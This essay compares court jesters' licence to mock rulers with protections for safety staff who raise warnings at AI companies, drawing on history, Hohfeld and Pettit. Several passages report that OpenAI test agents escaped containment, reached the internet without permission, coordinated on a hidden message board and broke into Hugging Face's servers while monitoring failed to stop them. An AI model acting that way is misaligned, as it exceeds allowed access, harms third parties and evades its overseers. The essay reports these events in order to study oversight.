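# The jester's privilege and protected dissent at AI companies

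## Court fools, AI company staff and the problem of bad news

The jester's privilege was the customary permission of a court fool to mock or criticise a ruler without punishment. The ruler granted this permission and could withdraw it. Safety staff at artificial intelligence companies are in a comparable position. Their employers encourage them to speak up about danger, but also write and interpret the policies on speaking up and decide who keeps a job. Both arrangements raise the question of whether people who can withdraw permission to speak will hear what they least want to hear.

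A *patron* here is anyone who grants such permission and can withdraw it, whether a monarch, an employer or, in some cases, a legislature. A patron most needs frank speech about threats to his plans or standing, but those are also the subjects on which he has most reason to revoke the permission. A speaker who sees this will keep to safer subjects, and the patron may then hear frank speech mostly about small matters. But a patron who punishes one frank speaker will have trouble finding another, which gives him a reason not to.

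Beatrice K. Otto's *Fools Are Everywhere* (2001), a survey of jesters around the world, describes much the same figure at courts in Europe, China, India, Persia and Africa. The Chinese word *you* meant an entertainer whose "words were without offence", provided he put his criticism into jokes, songs and dance and never remonstrated in earnest. Jesters usually had low rank and no faction, so a king did not have to treat their remarks as a bid for power. They could still lose their liberty, livelihood and occasionally their lives by speaking frankly, though in Otto's view they had little else to lose. A magazine article by Otto, also called *Fools Are Everywhere*, quotes the Victorian writer Frederick Millingen on the fools of the Bey of Tunis, who amused their master by the contrast between "their permitted insolence and his real power". Otto disagrees with one sceptic she came across, who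 thinks the truth-telling jester is largely a myth and the respected, official kind was a rarity found in only a few times and places.

### Why staff often know first

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Bullock and Arnold argued in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (2025) that often the only people able to identify a new model's dangers are those who helped to build it. They imagine a routine internal safety test in which a new model, with a little manipulation, plans cyberattacks that could cripple critical infrastructure. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases the model with safeguards that its employees think anyone could get round, and misdescribes the test results in public. Only people inside the company know the real results and how weak the safeguards are.

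Launch decisions can be just as hard to see. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which California's governor requested, gives the example of a company that releases a model without following the protocol in its own safety policy. The release may be dangerous but legal, so there may be no official whose job is to notice it.

Staff can hold early evidence of a danger without understanding what it means. In July 2026 a large group of AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Weeks earlier, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission, as Sabin reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026). Nobody outside OpenAI had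 this evidence, yet Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. Between those dates, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

Outsiders mostly see what a developer chooses to disclose. They could test released models themselves, but Bommasani and colleagues found that companies' terms of service often prohibit independent safety research. A researcher who demonstrates a flaw therefore risks a ban or legal action. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour for such work.

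After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave outside investigators limited access. It asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises and examined activity from 26 June to 13 July, although it had begun in May. The three investigators had well over a thousand long transcripts to review and relied on one of OpenAI's own models to read much of the material, according to Jackson and Ford's *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (2026). They had no access to the unreleased model that ran 95% of the agents.

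OpenAI was more forthcoming than it had to be. The original plan was for two days on site, and METR (2026) credits the company with inviting the investigators back twice and sharing broader data. The investigators also state that, apart from exceptions they mark, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Greenblatt wrote that their understanding of what had happened "shifted greatly" once they had the extra data. If OpenAI had stopped at two days, they would have published a different account without any way of knowing it, though an employee with access to the full logs would have known.

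### The terms of employment and of speaking up

Many of the leading developers are in California, where employment is *at-will* by default, as in most of the United States. An employer may dismiss a worker at any time for any reason the law does not forbid, and need not state the reason. When OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, it publicly cited a "breach of trust" and gave little further detail, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

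Contracts add to this. In a *confidentiality agreement*, an employee promises not to pass on the company's private information. Companies usually have policies to the same effect, and OpenAI said the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". A *non-disparagement agreement* is broader, because the signer promises not to criticise the company, even with facts that are already public. OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign one in 2024, then apologised and promised not to enforce it.

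AI companies also pay their staff partly in equity, meaning shares or rights to shares, which employees come to own in stages over several years. *Unvested equity* is the part they do not own yet. An engineer who loses her job at an AI company a month before one of these dates ordinarily loses the shares due on it, so nobody has to threaten her for her to see what a quarrel might cost. (OpenAI's 2024 papers went further and put at risk *vested* equity, which employees had already earned.)

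*Internal dissent* is disagreement or warning voiced to colleagues, managers or the board. In 2025, for instance, about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the Canadian police to a user who had described gun violence. *Whistleblowing* is reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, through a special internal channel or outside the organisation. A tester in Bullock and Arnold's imagined company would be a whistleblower if she took the alarming results in confidence to a government agency. If the company then fired her, they doubted she would have any legal recourse under the law as it stood in June 2025, before California legislated on the subject.

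Whether an employee is whistleblowing or just passing on bad news can affect their legal protection. Bommasani and colleagues note that existing laws tend to protect whistleblowers only if the topic qualifies and the report goes through established channels. A good deal of bad news starts as a remark in a meeting, which those laws may not cover.

*Retaliation* is harm done to someone for raising a concern, and most of the argument is about whether the concern was the reason for the harm. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers, wrote that OpenAI had "fired [them] for prioritizing safety" over its near-term corporate interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". A *pretext* is a stated reason that hides the real one. An employee who suspects a pretext has to show what her employer was thinking, and most of the evidence for that is in the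 employer's files.

### Unpunished, heard, acted on

In the familiar jester story, the fool jokes, and the king laughs and changes his mind. The fool goes unpunished, his message reaches someone who can act on it, and that person acts. A protection for AI company staff might secure any one of these outcomes without the others.

Whistleblower law mainly protects people from punishment. Bommasani and colleagues define whistleblower protections as legal safeguards that prohibit retaliation against people who report wrongdoing, and an employer could satisfy that definition without ever reading the report. People can also be punished and still be heard. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed posted a letter to the company's safety oversight groups, and their concerns became much more widely known than they would have if the researchers had kept their jobs.

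Whether a warning reaches the right people depends partly on the systems that carry it. In late June 2026, about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert, and the people who responded traced it to agents using the message board. On-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. Forlini adds that the company's monitoring failed to alert the researchers who were running the test. OpenAI has since conceded that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. On this account, the problems were poor monitoring and a misreading of the evidence, and a promise not to punish anyone would not have fixed either.

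In the debate about the Canadian user, the bad news may well have reached management. An automated system had flagged the user's posts and escalated them to staff. According to the technology news site The Decoder, management decided against telling the police. The company said the posts did not point to a "credible and imminent" danger that the user would seriously hurt someone, and it blocked the account instead. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The broadcaster DW reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later told the town he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police.

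Accounts differ on who made the decision. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert* (2026), which draws on *Wall Street Journal* reporting, says the employees debated the matter and decided not to alert the police. In that account, there was no recommendation to overrule. But plaintiffs suing OpenAI allege that staff recommended alerting the police and that the global affairs team, under the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled them, according to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI denies this. If the plaintiffs are right, people with the power to act rejected the warning, and guaranteeing the employees' jobs would not have changed that.

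A rule protecting dissent can reasonably require the person in charge to answer a warning and keep a record of receiving it. It should not require the company to act on every warning, because that would let anyone who objected to a decision control it, and objectors are sometimes wrong.

### Where the comparison with jesters fails

A jester was a household entertainer, and his joking helped keep him safe because the king could laugh and nobody lost face. He also needed no evidence. An engineer at an AI company is an expert under contract, and her warning is useful only if she means it seriously and can say which model and test it concerns and what the result was. Her confidentiality agreement covers those details, so the more useful she makes a warning to anyone outside the company, the closer she comes to breaking her contract. She is also less detached than the jester was. She has colleagues,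 shares and perhaps strong opinions about which project deserves funding, and a manager who dislikes her warning can attribute it to any of these. But unlike the jester, she has written terms that a court may enforce against her employer.

An engineer at a frontier developer can also resign, take her skills to a competitor and, subject to whatever she has signed, explain publicly why she left. Some jesters had little say even in taking the post. Russian nobles generally chose their fools from among their serfs. When Elector Ernst of Saxony wanted the goose-herd Claus Narr as his fool in the fifteenth century, Otto relates, he asked the young man's father and paid him twenty guilders for the geese Claus had strangled. A German named Paul Wüst did refuse a duke's offer, with an insult, but a man who had become a court fool depended on his master's favour. An engineer who resigns gives up her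 unvested equity and stops seeing the test results, and after a few months much of what she knows about the company's models is out of date.

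## What court jesters could say and what it cost them

Otto argues that the jester's licence was not a European invention. An appendix to her book lists 334 fools by name. She treats Europe as the exception. European court jesters flourished for about four hundred years, during a wider medieval and Renaissance craze for folly, and disappeared when the craze ended. Chinese jesters had a much longer history and are more fully documented. In an interview on her publisher's page *Jesters and April Fools on the Web*, Otto says that jesters had a recognised freedom to speak, which distinguished them from the acrobats and musicians at the same courts.

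One of the oldest stories about that freedom comes from Sima Qian's *Records of the Grand Historian*, a Chinese history of about 100 BC. King Zhuang of Chu wanted to bury his favourite horse with the honours due to a high official. When his ministers objected, he threatened to execute anyone who raised the matter again. The entertainer You Meng then came into the hall weeping and complained that the honours were too modest. He said the horse deserved a king's funeral, with a jade coffin and foreign envoys, so that every other ruler would know that the king valued horses above men. The king asked whether he had really been so wrong, and sent the carcass to the palace kitchens.

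Otto describes a standard technique in which the jester agrees with a foolish plan so wholeheartedly that its foolishness becomes obvious, and the king can drop it without anyone having contradicted him.

In a European story, nobody dared to tell Philip VI of France that the English had destroyed a French fleet at Sluys in 1340. His jester broke the news by calling the English sailors cowards who lacked the courage to jump into the sea like the brave French. This is unusual among jester stories because the king learns something he did not know. King Zhuang already knew what he had planned for his horse, and You Meng gave him an opinion that his ministers shared but could no longer voice.

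Many jokes posed no threat to the ruler's plans. A Chinese emperor once gave his jester Dongfang Shuo a list of the country's most famous scholars and asked how he compared with them. Dongfang Shuo described the scholars puffing out their jowls and mincing along in ranks, and said he was equal to all of them put together.

Otto reports that rulers in the Chinese records heeded or even rewarded a jester's warnings far more often than they ignored or punished them. The Christian Science Monitor's review, *Even despots need a good laugh*, gives a gloomier interpretation of the same evidence: people under a despot may be able to tell the truth only by joking.

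### Natural and artificial fools

People in Tudor England distinguished *natural* fools, who had an intellectual disability, from *artificial* fools, who were skilled comedians. The historian Peter Andersson, biographer of Henry VIII's fool Will Somer, said in the Folger Shakespeare Library's podcast *Will Somer* (2023) that most fools of the period were probably natural ones and that most monarchs preferred them.

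A natural fool's excuse for an insult was that he had no pretenses or schemes and so meant no harm. One strand of theology also held that such "innocents" were closer to God than other people. An artificial fool knew what he was saying. His excuse was that he was performing, and it worked only as long as the audience accepted that he was joking.

It could be hard to tell whether a fool was simple or only pretending to be. In a logic textbook of 1553, Somer praises a bishop's fine "base" voice and adds that the bishop once preached as base a sermon as he had ever heard. The London Review of Books essay *I must eat my creame*, on Andersson's biography, points out that nobody can tell whether Somer intended the pun. A clever man had good reason to pretend. In the play *Misogonus*, from about 1571, a fool acts simple in front of his master and drops the act when he is alone with the audience.

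The natural fool's excuse also made him easier to ignore, since a king who believed his fool did not understand what he was saying had no need to treat it as advice. But some people thought a man who could not lie was an especially good witness. After Somer's death, Catholic and Protestant writers both quoted sayings of his, probably invented, to support their own side.

Neither excuse kept a fool from being hit. The court poet John Heywood wrote a long list of the ways people beat, pulled and spat at fools, and added that even Somer was sometimes treated this way. A legal deposition of 1532 describes some of the king's servants handling a royal fool, either Somer or his predecessor, so roughly that he fell from his horse. Nothing in these accounts connects the violence to anything the fools had said, so permission to speak might not have protected them from it.

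### Henry VIII turns on his fool

The best evidence of a king punishing his own fool is a coded letter of July 1535, published in *Spain*, a calendar of diplomatic papers on British History Online. Eustace Chapuys, the ambassador of the Emperor Charles V, wrote that Henry VIII had "nearly murdered his own fool, a simple and innocent man". In Henry's presence, the fool had spoken well of Catherine of Aragon, whom Henry had put aside to marry Anne Boleyn, and of Catherine's daughter Mary. He had then called Anne a whore and her daughter Elizabeth a bastard. Henry banished him from court, and the Grand Esquire, a senior courtier, took him in and hid him.

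Chapuys's account is much better evidence than a joke in a later book, because he was writing privately about something that had happened "the other day". He was not neutral, though, since Catherine was his master's aunt and he habitually called Anne "the concubine". His description also suggests that Henry's fool had the natural fool's excuse and that it did not protect him.

The fool was probably Somer, whose name first appears in the royal wardrobe accounts in June 1535. If so, he lost his place only for a time, and Henry forgave him. The Tudor Society's *Court fools William Somer and Jane the Fool* describes Somer working his way back into favour and later serving Edward VI and Mary I. The fool had been far ruder than Thomas More, the former Lord Chancellor, who was beheaded that same July after trying for years to say nothing about the marriage.

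### Archibald Armstrong

According to tradition, Archibald Armstrong, known as Archy, was a Scottish sheep thief before he became jester to James VI. He followed James to London when the king inherited the English throne. In 1611 he received a pension of two shillings a day, and by 1617 people believed he had enough influence to have obtained a royal pension for a kinsman.

According to a report of October 1618, James banished Armstrong from court for misbehaviour. He must have returned, because in 1623 he went to Spain with Prince Charles and the Duke of Buckingham, the king's favourite, who were trying to arrange Charles's marriage to a Spanish princess. Armstrong teased the princess's ladies about the defeat of the Armada and told Buckingham to his face that he was handling the trip badly. Buckingham threatened to have him hanged. Armstrong is supposed to have replied that dukes had often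 been hanged for insolence, but never fools for talking.

Charles I kept Armstrong on when he became king in 1625 and later gave him a thousand acres in Ireland. After Buckingham's death, Armstrong's favourite target was William Laud, who became Archbishop of Canterbury in 1633. Laud was very short and disliked remarks about it. Armstrong said grace in his presence and offered "great praise" to God and "little laud to the devil".

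In 1637 Charles I and Archbishop Laud imposed a new prayer book on the Scottish church, and Scots rioted against it. The following March, news reached London of a royal proclamation at Stirling defending the book. According to Rushworth's *Historical Collections*, a seventeenth-century compilation of state papers, the king's jester, Archibald Armstrong, met Laud on the 11th as Laud was going to the king's council. Armstrong asked him, "Whea's feule now?" ("Who's the fool now?"), and whether he had not heard the news from Stirling about the liturgy.

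Laud complained, and the council dealt with the matter that day. Two witnesses confirmed that Armstrong had spoken the "scandalous words of a high nature". The king, with the council's advice, ordered that Armstrong should have his fool's coat pulled over his head, lose his post and leave the court. Officials carried out the order at once. Rushworth lists Laud second among those present, after the king, so the man Armstrong had insulted sat on the council that advised on the punishment.

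Armstrong had built his reputation on remarks like this. *Uncouth language to a Princes ears* (2011), an article about his career, concludes that he was acting in character, and describes the boundaries of acceptable criticism at the time as "fluid". The circumstances had changed more than he had, because he was now joking about a visibly failing policy to the man most closely associated with it. Armstrong was also right about the danger, as Charles led an army against the Scots the next year.

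Armstrong lost only his job for insulting an archbishop, which was a light punishment by the standards of the time. The Attorney-General had accused John Lilburne of printing and distributing seditious books, and in February 1638 the court of Star Chamber had sentenced him for refusing to take an oath and answer questions. It fined him £500 and ordered him to be whipped through the streets, pilloried and imprisoned. He stayed in prison until November 1640. Charles had also imprisoned members of Parliament over their conduct there. Lilburne's offence was of a different kind from Armstrong's, since he was accused of addressing the public in print and had openly defied a court.

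He kept his money and became a lender in London, where people complained to the Privy Council and the House of Lords about his sharp practice. In 1641, while Laud was under arrest, he published the pamphlet *Archy's Dream* and blamed his exile on "Canterburie's malice" in its title. He later lived on his estate in Cumberland. He outlived both Laud and Charles, who were beheaded, and died in 1672.

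### The fool on stage

Shakespeare wrote his best-known fools while Elizabeth I and James I kept real ones. In *Twelfth Night*, the fool Feste proves to the countess Olivia that she is foolish to mourn a brother whose soul she believes is in heaven. When her steward takes offence on her behalf, she tells him there is "no slander in an allowed fool". But Feste's freedom to mock her does not excuse his absences, and earlier in the same scene another servant warns him that Olivia may hang him or dismiss him for being away too long.

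Lear's Fool is less safe. When he mocks the king for giving away his kingdom, Lear warns him to "take heed" of the whip. The Fool later says that Lear's daughters will have him whipped for telling the truth, that Lear will have him whipped for lying, and that he is sometimes whipped for saying nothing. Lear's daughter Goneril complains that the Fool is "all-licensed". By this point Lear has given his power to her and her sister, so he can no longer make anyone else respect the Fool's permission to speak.

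Audiences evidently found it believable that fools were allowed to speak freely and that they could be whipped. The plays are weaker evidence that real fools gave shrewd advice. Robert Armin, the actor who played Feste and Lear's Fool, collected stories about earlier fools, including Somer. Andersson suggests that these stories, told after the fools had died, already made them out to be cleverer truth-tellers than they were, and that Armin based a new kind of stage fool on the stories.

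### How far to trust the stories

None of Somer's jokes survives in a reliable form. A 1637 jestbook, published more than seventy years after his death and presented as his biography, describes Cardinal Wolsey biting his lip after one of Somer's attacks. That detail was probably invented, but Enid Welsford copied the passage into her 1935 history of the fool, and Sandra Billington quoted Welsford in a 1984 history.

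Good jokes were also retold about different fools. In one story, Paul Wüst refuses to serve a German duke and says the duke should father his own fool. Somer gives the same reply when Henry VIII offers him a job, adding that Henry has had so many wives that one of them ought to have produced a fool by now. But Somer was at court by June 1535, when Henry had married only twice. The story of a goose-herd who accidentally strangles his geese is told about both Claus Narr in fifteenth-century Saxony and Jamie Fleeman in eighteenth-century Scotland.

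Even well-documented events acquired extra details. The Gentleman's Magazine's *Archibald Armstrong, Jester*, from 1821, adds a flogging to Armstrong's dismissal, though the council's order mentions none. Another old account of Armstrong's life, reproduced by Lakes Guides, repeats one of his retorts, then notes that he was no longer the king's fool when he supposedly made it. Sima Qian's account of You Meng's speech has similar problems, since it dates from some five centuries after King Zhuang and its imaginary funeral includes envoys from states that did not exist in the king's lifetime.

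This matters for Otto's claim that Chinese rulers usually listened. Sima Qian put You Meng in a chapter about people who had got their way by wit, so he had no reason to include jesters who failed. Jokes that jesters decided not to make would also have gone unrecorded. Official papers may have the opposite bias, because a dismissal required an order, while a king who laughed and did nothing created no paperwork. Counting anecdotes therefore cannot show how often jesters spoke frankly or how often they suffered for it.

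Andersson doubts that truth-telling was Somer's job. He finds no good evidence that Somer was a political adviser, and thinks people at court laughed at things Somer may not have meant as jokes. The sceptic whom Otto quotes accepts that there were respected, official jesters only in Italy in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries and in England around 1600. Otto replies that the jester's reputation for honesty is much older than Erasmus, whose *Praise of Folly* (1511) helped to popularise it. But the age of that reputation doesn't show that jesters deserved it.

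The letter of 1535 and the council order of 1638 show that real fools said dangerous things to powerful people, but neither suggests that anyone at court thought the fool was doing his duty.

### Where the limits lay

Both of these fools got into trouble for insulting someone close to the king. The stories, which may not be reliable, include many jokes about rulers themselves that went unpunished. The French jester Marais told his king that he could not have borne to eat alone and relieve himself in public, as the king did. When a nineteenth-century Shah of Persia asked whether food was short, his jester Karim Shir'ei said it must be, since His Majesty was eating only five times a day. A king who laughs at a joke about himself looks secure, but if he laughs at one about his wife or his archbishop, he appears to be taking the fool's side against them, and they can complain to him afterwards.

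Armstrong survived insulting Buckingham, so ministers were not always off limits. Subject and timing seem to have mattered too. The fool of 1535 questioned who was the lawful queen and which daughter was legitimate while Henry was executing people who would not accept his new position as head of the Church. Armstrong mocked a religious policy that was about to cause a war. Both men spoke about the most dangerous political question of the moment, on which the king most needed someone to tell him he was wrong.

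Their manner probably did not help. Calling the queen a whore is not a joke, and Armstrong's question to Laud was barely one. You Meng, by contrast, never openly disagreed with the king. But a jester who disguises criticism as a joke risks the ruler enjoying the joke and ignoring the criticism.

The usual penalty was dismissal from court, sometimes only for a while, though Otto accepts that a few jesters lost their lives. A ruler could also refuse to see a jester, as Elizabeth I did with John Pace, an educated man, because his humour was too bitter. In 1625, more than thirty years after Pace's death, Francis Bacon wrote that some courtiers had persuaded her to see him by promising that he would keep within bounds. When he came in, she said, "Now we shall hear of our faults." Pace replied that he did not usually talk about things the whole town was already discussing.

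## A licence compared with a right

Elizabeth I had given John Pace a permission and owed him nothing further, so if she had thrown him out for his answer, he could have called her bad-tempered but hardly unjust. In 1913 the American law professor Wesley Hohfeld defined terms that distinguish a permission from a right precisely.

### Hohfeld's four pairs

Hohfeld complained that lawyers used the word "right" for several different things and drew false conclusions as a result. He distinguished four of them and paired each with the other person's legal position.

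A *claim* is a right in the strict sense. If a landowner has a claim that her neighbour keep off her field, the neighbour has a *duty* to keep off. A *privilege* is only the absence of a duty. The landowner may walk across her own field because she has no duty to keep off it. The neighbour then has a *no-right*, Hohfeld's term for having no claim that she keep off.

A privilege does not by itself give anyone else a duty. Hohfeld imagined the owners of a shrimp salad telling a man that he may eat it if he can, but that they do not promise not to interfere. He does no wrong by eating it. If one of the owners grips the dish so tightly that he cannot reach the food, the owner does him no wrong either.

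The remaining pairs are about changing people's legal positions. Someone with a *power* can change another person's position, and that person has a *liability*, meaning exposure to the change. Someone with an *immunity* is safe from such a change, and the person who cannot make it has a *disability*. The neighbour cannot sell the landowner's field, so the landowner has an immunity against him. If a court authorises a sheriff to sell it to pay her debts, the sheriff has a power and she has a liability.

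A king who tells his fool to speak freely gives him a privilege, since the fool no longer has a duty to keep quiet. If the king also promises not to punish him, the fool has a claim of a sort, though he would have to press it before the king's own judges. Even then he has no immunity, because the king keeps the power to change the rule. The king could forbid jokes about his wife in the morning and have the fool whipped for making one that afternoon. Armstrong fared worse, because he lost his post for something he had said while he still held his licence. A privilege alone does not stop a king from withdrawing permission to speak or from punishing a fool for having used it.

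Hohfeld also noticed that a person can have a power and a duty not to use it. A landowner who has contracted with one man never to sell to another can still make the sale. The buyer gets the land, and the landowner has only broken her contract. A company that promises an engineer not to dismiss her is in much the same position. The engineer has a claim and the company has a duty, but if the company dismisses her anyway, she still loses her job.

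### The racegoer's ticket

The English case *Wood v Leadbitter* (1845) concerned a revoked permission. Wood had bought a guinea ticket to the grandstand and enclosure at the four-day Doncaster races of 1843. Lord Eglintoun, the steward, wanted him out because of alleged malpractice at an earlier meeting. Leadbitter, a police officer, told Wood to leave and, when he refused, took him by the arm and removed him. Wood sued for assault and false imprisonment.

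Wood lost, although the judges assumed that he had behaved perfectly well. According to the judgment, which legalguide.ie's *Licences General* reprints, Eglintoun could order him out "without returning the guinea, and without assigning any reason", as long as he gave Wood notice and a reasonable time to leave. In property law a licence makes lawful what would otherwise be trespass, and "a mere license is revocable". It becomes irrevocable if it comes with a grant of property. An owner who lets someone hunt in his park can withdraw his permission, but if he has also validly granted the hunter the deer he kills, he cannot stop the hunter from coming in to fetch one. A right to remain on another person's land needed a deed under seal, and Wood had only a ticket. Paying for the ticket made no difference, though the judges left open whether he could sue someone for breach of contract.

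Later courts thought this was unfair. In March 1913 a Mr Hurst paid sixpence for a seat at a cinema in Kensington, where he wanted to see pictures of Lake Garda. The staff believed he had got in without paying. A policeman refused to put him out, so the porter lifted him from his seat. A jury found that he had paid, and the Court of Appeal upheld his damages. Lord Justice Buckley reasoned that the cinema had sold him the whole performance and so had agreed not to revoke his licence before the end. Otherwise, Buckley said, an opera house could eject a man because a favoured patron disliked sitting near him. (Something close to that had happened to Armstrong.)

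In 1948 Viscount Simon said in the House of Lords that *Wood v Leadbitter* should no longer count as an authority. A ticket-holder who behaves himself may stay until the event is over. He thought an owner could still revoke permission given without payment, but a man halfway across a field at that moment would not become a trespasser before he had time to leave it.

English courts eventually began to enforce some licences instead of only awarding damages when they were revoked. In April 1979 Great Yarmouth's council agreed to let a pavilion to the National Front, a far-right party, for its conference that October. Labour took control of the council in May and tried to cancel. In *Verrall v Great Yarmouth Borough Council* (1980), the Court of Appeal held the council to the agreement, even though the party had not yet moved in. Their predecessors' permission bound the new councillors, who could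 not cancel it by paying compensation.

In *Cowell v The Rosehill Racecourse Company Limited* (1937), a majority of the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, had refused to follow the decision about Hurst. Albert Cowell said that he had paid four shillings to watch the races, that the company had promised not to revoke his licence, and that its staff had then thrown him out. He sued for £5,000 for assault. The majority held that the company's revocation of the licence took effect even if it was wrongful, so Cowell became a trespasser. He might recover damages for the broken contract, but not for the assault.

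Chief Justice Latham supported this conclusion by comparing Cowell with a dismissed employee. A worker's right to earn a living under a contract matters at least as much as a right to watch horses, he wrote, yet an employer who dismisses someone in breach of contract can keep her off the premises. Even if the employer admits the breach, a court will award her damages but will not order the employer to take her back. This is the default rule for employment contracts, though statutes can change it. The employer therefore has a reason not to dismiss her but can still do so.

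Latham also saw a danger in licences that nobody can revoke. If too many ticket holders crowd into a theatre, someone must be able to send a few of them out without being sued by each. Employers likewise need to be able to dismiss people who do their jobs badly or give away secrets. Viscount Simon's condition of good behaviour partly addresses this, but somebody has to decide who has behaved well, and they can be wrong, as Hurst's cinema was when it ejected him for a respectable but false reason.

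### The kindly master

Most patrons, most of the time, do not revoke anything. The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks that a person who lives by someone else's permission is unfree even then. He defends republicanism, by which he means a tradition of political thought going back to ancient Rome, and his central example is a slave with a kindly master. The argument runs as follows:

1. The master lets the slave do as he likes and never interferes.
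2. The master could interfere whenever he wanted, and nothing except his own goodwill prevents it.
3. The slave therefore does as he likes only while the master stays well disposed, which is to say by the master's permission.
4. Someone who can act only by another's permission is subject to that person's will, and so is not free.

So the slave is unfree although nobody interferes with him, and an even kinder master would not make him free. Lovett and Pettit (2019) state the general principle in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, where a person is free to do something or not to the extent that nobody else has the "uncontrolled ability to interfere voluntarily" in the choice. Interference includes preventing, penalising, threatening and deceiving. A person is *dominated* when someone else has this ability, whether or not it is used, and only a check from outside the powerful person's own will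 removes the domination.

The first three steps describe the example, so the argument depends on the fourth. Pettit supports it mainly by appealing to an old intuition. He told the online magazine Persuasion that the Romans thought that to be free you had to be free of a "boss". In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he describes freedom as independence that the law secures, and holds that any shortfall in that independence makes a person less free, however much latitude a master allows.

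The slave also has a reason to flatter. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) quotes Pettit's remark that nobody becomes free by "cozying up to the powerful and keeping them sweet". Pettit uses what he calls the eyeball test to judge whether a person has enough protection. She passes if she can look others in the eye without having any reason to fear them or defer to them because of their power to interfere.

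Pettit would call the slave unfree even if the slave never flattered anyone. But the flattery is what harms a patron who needs to hear bad news, because a slave who flatters him also keeps quiet about anything that would spoil his mood. A kindly master may never find this out, because he has punished nobody and can sincerely believe that his household speaks its mind.

On this account, deference at work can have sources other than domination. Lovett and Pettit give the example of deferring to someone who has the deciding vote on one's pay rise. Such deference is hard to separate from domination in practice. If a manager withholds a rise because an engineer criticised a launch, he has penalised her for speaking, which Lovett and Pettit list as a form of interference.

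### Does it matter if punishment is unlikely?

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two of Pettit's main critics, think that the probability of interference makes a person less free, whereas Pettit thinks the mere power to interfere is enough. On their view, a slave is less free than other people because his master may well interfere, or because the slave avoids punishment only by being servile. If there were no chance of interference, the master's power would not reduce the slave's freedom. Kramer gives the example of a gentle giant who could overpower all his neighbours but lives apart from them, foraging and meditating. He agrees that the giant dominates them but denies that they are any less free.

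Pettit's side replies that it also cares about probability, but a different one. The chance that a manager punishes a remark is the chance that he wants to, multiplied by the chance that he succeeds if he wants to. Kindness reduces the first chance and protection reduces the second. Lovett and Pettit want the second to be as low as possible, however small the first is.

At one invented company, a kindly manager would want to punish only one frank remark in a hundred, but nothing would stop him. At another, the managers would want to punish half of all frank remarks, but an independent panel blocks 98 per cent of their attempts. At either company, an engineer who makes a frank remark has a 1 per cent chance of being punished for it. On these figures, Carter and Kramer would have no reason to call one engineer freer than the other, but Pettit would prefer the company with the panel.

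Those figures are averages over every kind of remark, and bad news is riskier than the average remark. Suppose the engineer reports a test result that would delay a launch by six months, and the chance that her manager wants to punish her rises to 60 per cent at both companies. Her risk of punishment is then 60 per cent under the kindly manager and 1.2 per cent at the company with the panel. Carter and Kramer can accept this, because their measure gives the same answer when applied to that particular remark. They and Pettit still disagree about the gentle giant, who would leave people alone whatever they said about him, but an engineer would need very good evidence before she treated her manager as a gentle giant.

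Another critic, Niko Kolodny, thinks the problem with having a kindly master is the slave's inferior status. As Simpson summarises the idea, a slave who was certain that his master would never interfere would have no need to grovel, but the relationship would still be corrupt because one man ranks below the other. The objection fits a court fool rather well. It would count against employment only so far as a manager's authority makes an engineer his inferior outside the job as well as in it.

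### Who controls the protector?

Simpson's own objection is to Pettit's remedy, which is an outside protector, normally the state, that restrains the master. A state strong enough to do that could also oppress its citizens, so Pettit relies on the people to restrain it by voting, protesting and, in the last resort, revolting. But people who could together bring down a government could also unite against any one person, and only their goodwill stops them. Simpson concludes that, by Pettit's standard, the people dominate everybody and freedom is impossible.

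Simpson illustrates this with three masters and one slave. No single master is strong enough to interfere with the slave, but any two together are. All three happen to be benevolent, but the slave still depends on their goodwill and would be wise to keep them happy. If one kindly master makes the slave unfree, Simpson sees no reason why three would not.

Lovett and Pettit answer that people who might one day join forces do not yet have the ability to interfere. Two men living near a park might each like to attack a woman who jogs there, but they cannot do it together until each knows what the other wants and they have a plan to meet. People who already share such an understanding do have the ability. Their example is a café in the American South in the early twentieth century whose white customers all know that if one of them orders a Black customer out, the others will back him.

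This answer is more convincing about strangers in a park than about a company. When two votes out of three on a board are enough to dismiss an engineer, the directors already have a scheduled meeting and a voting procedure, so any two need only agree. Legislators have procedures too, but repealing a law takes a majority of them, acting in public, and the repeal normally affects many people besides the engineer.

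Lovett and Pettit accept that total protection is impossible and ask for enough to pass the eyeball test. Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, thinks republican freedom may be attainable but finds its requirement of protection too vague to be sure. Simpson concludes that everyone's freedom depends partly on other people's virtue. If he is right, people can take away any protection a speaker has, but some protections are harder to take away than others.

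### Degrees of revocability

A protection is least safe when the person who can revoke it is also the person being criticised, or has to work with that person every day. Charles I could dismiss Armstrong on the day Laud complained. A protection is safer if revoking it requires the agreement of several people who have no stake in the quarrel.

Revoking a licence can also have consequences for whoever revokes it. Lord Eglintoun did not even have to return Wood's guinea, but the cinema had to pay Hurst damages. A patron may also lose people's trust.

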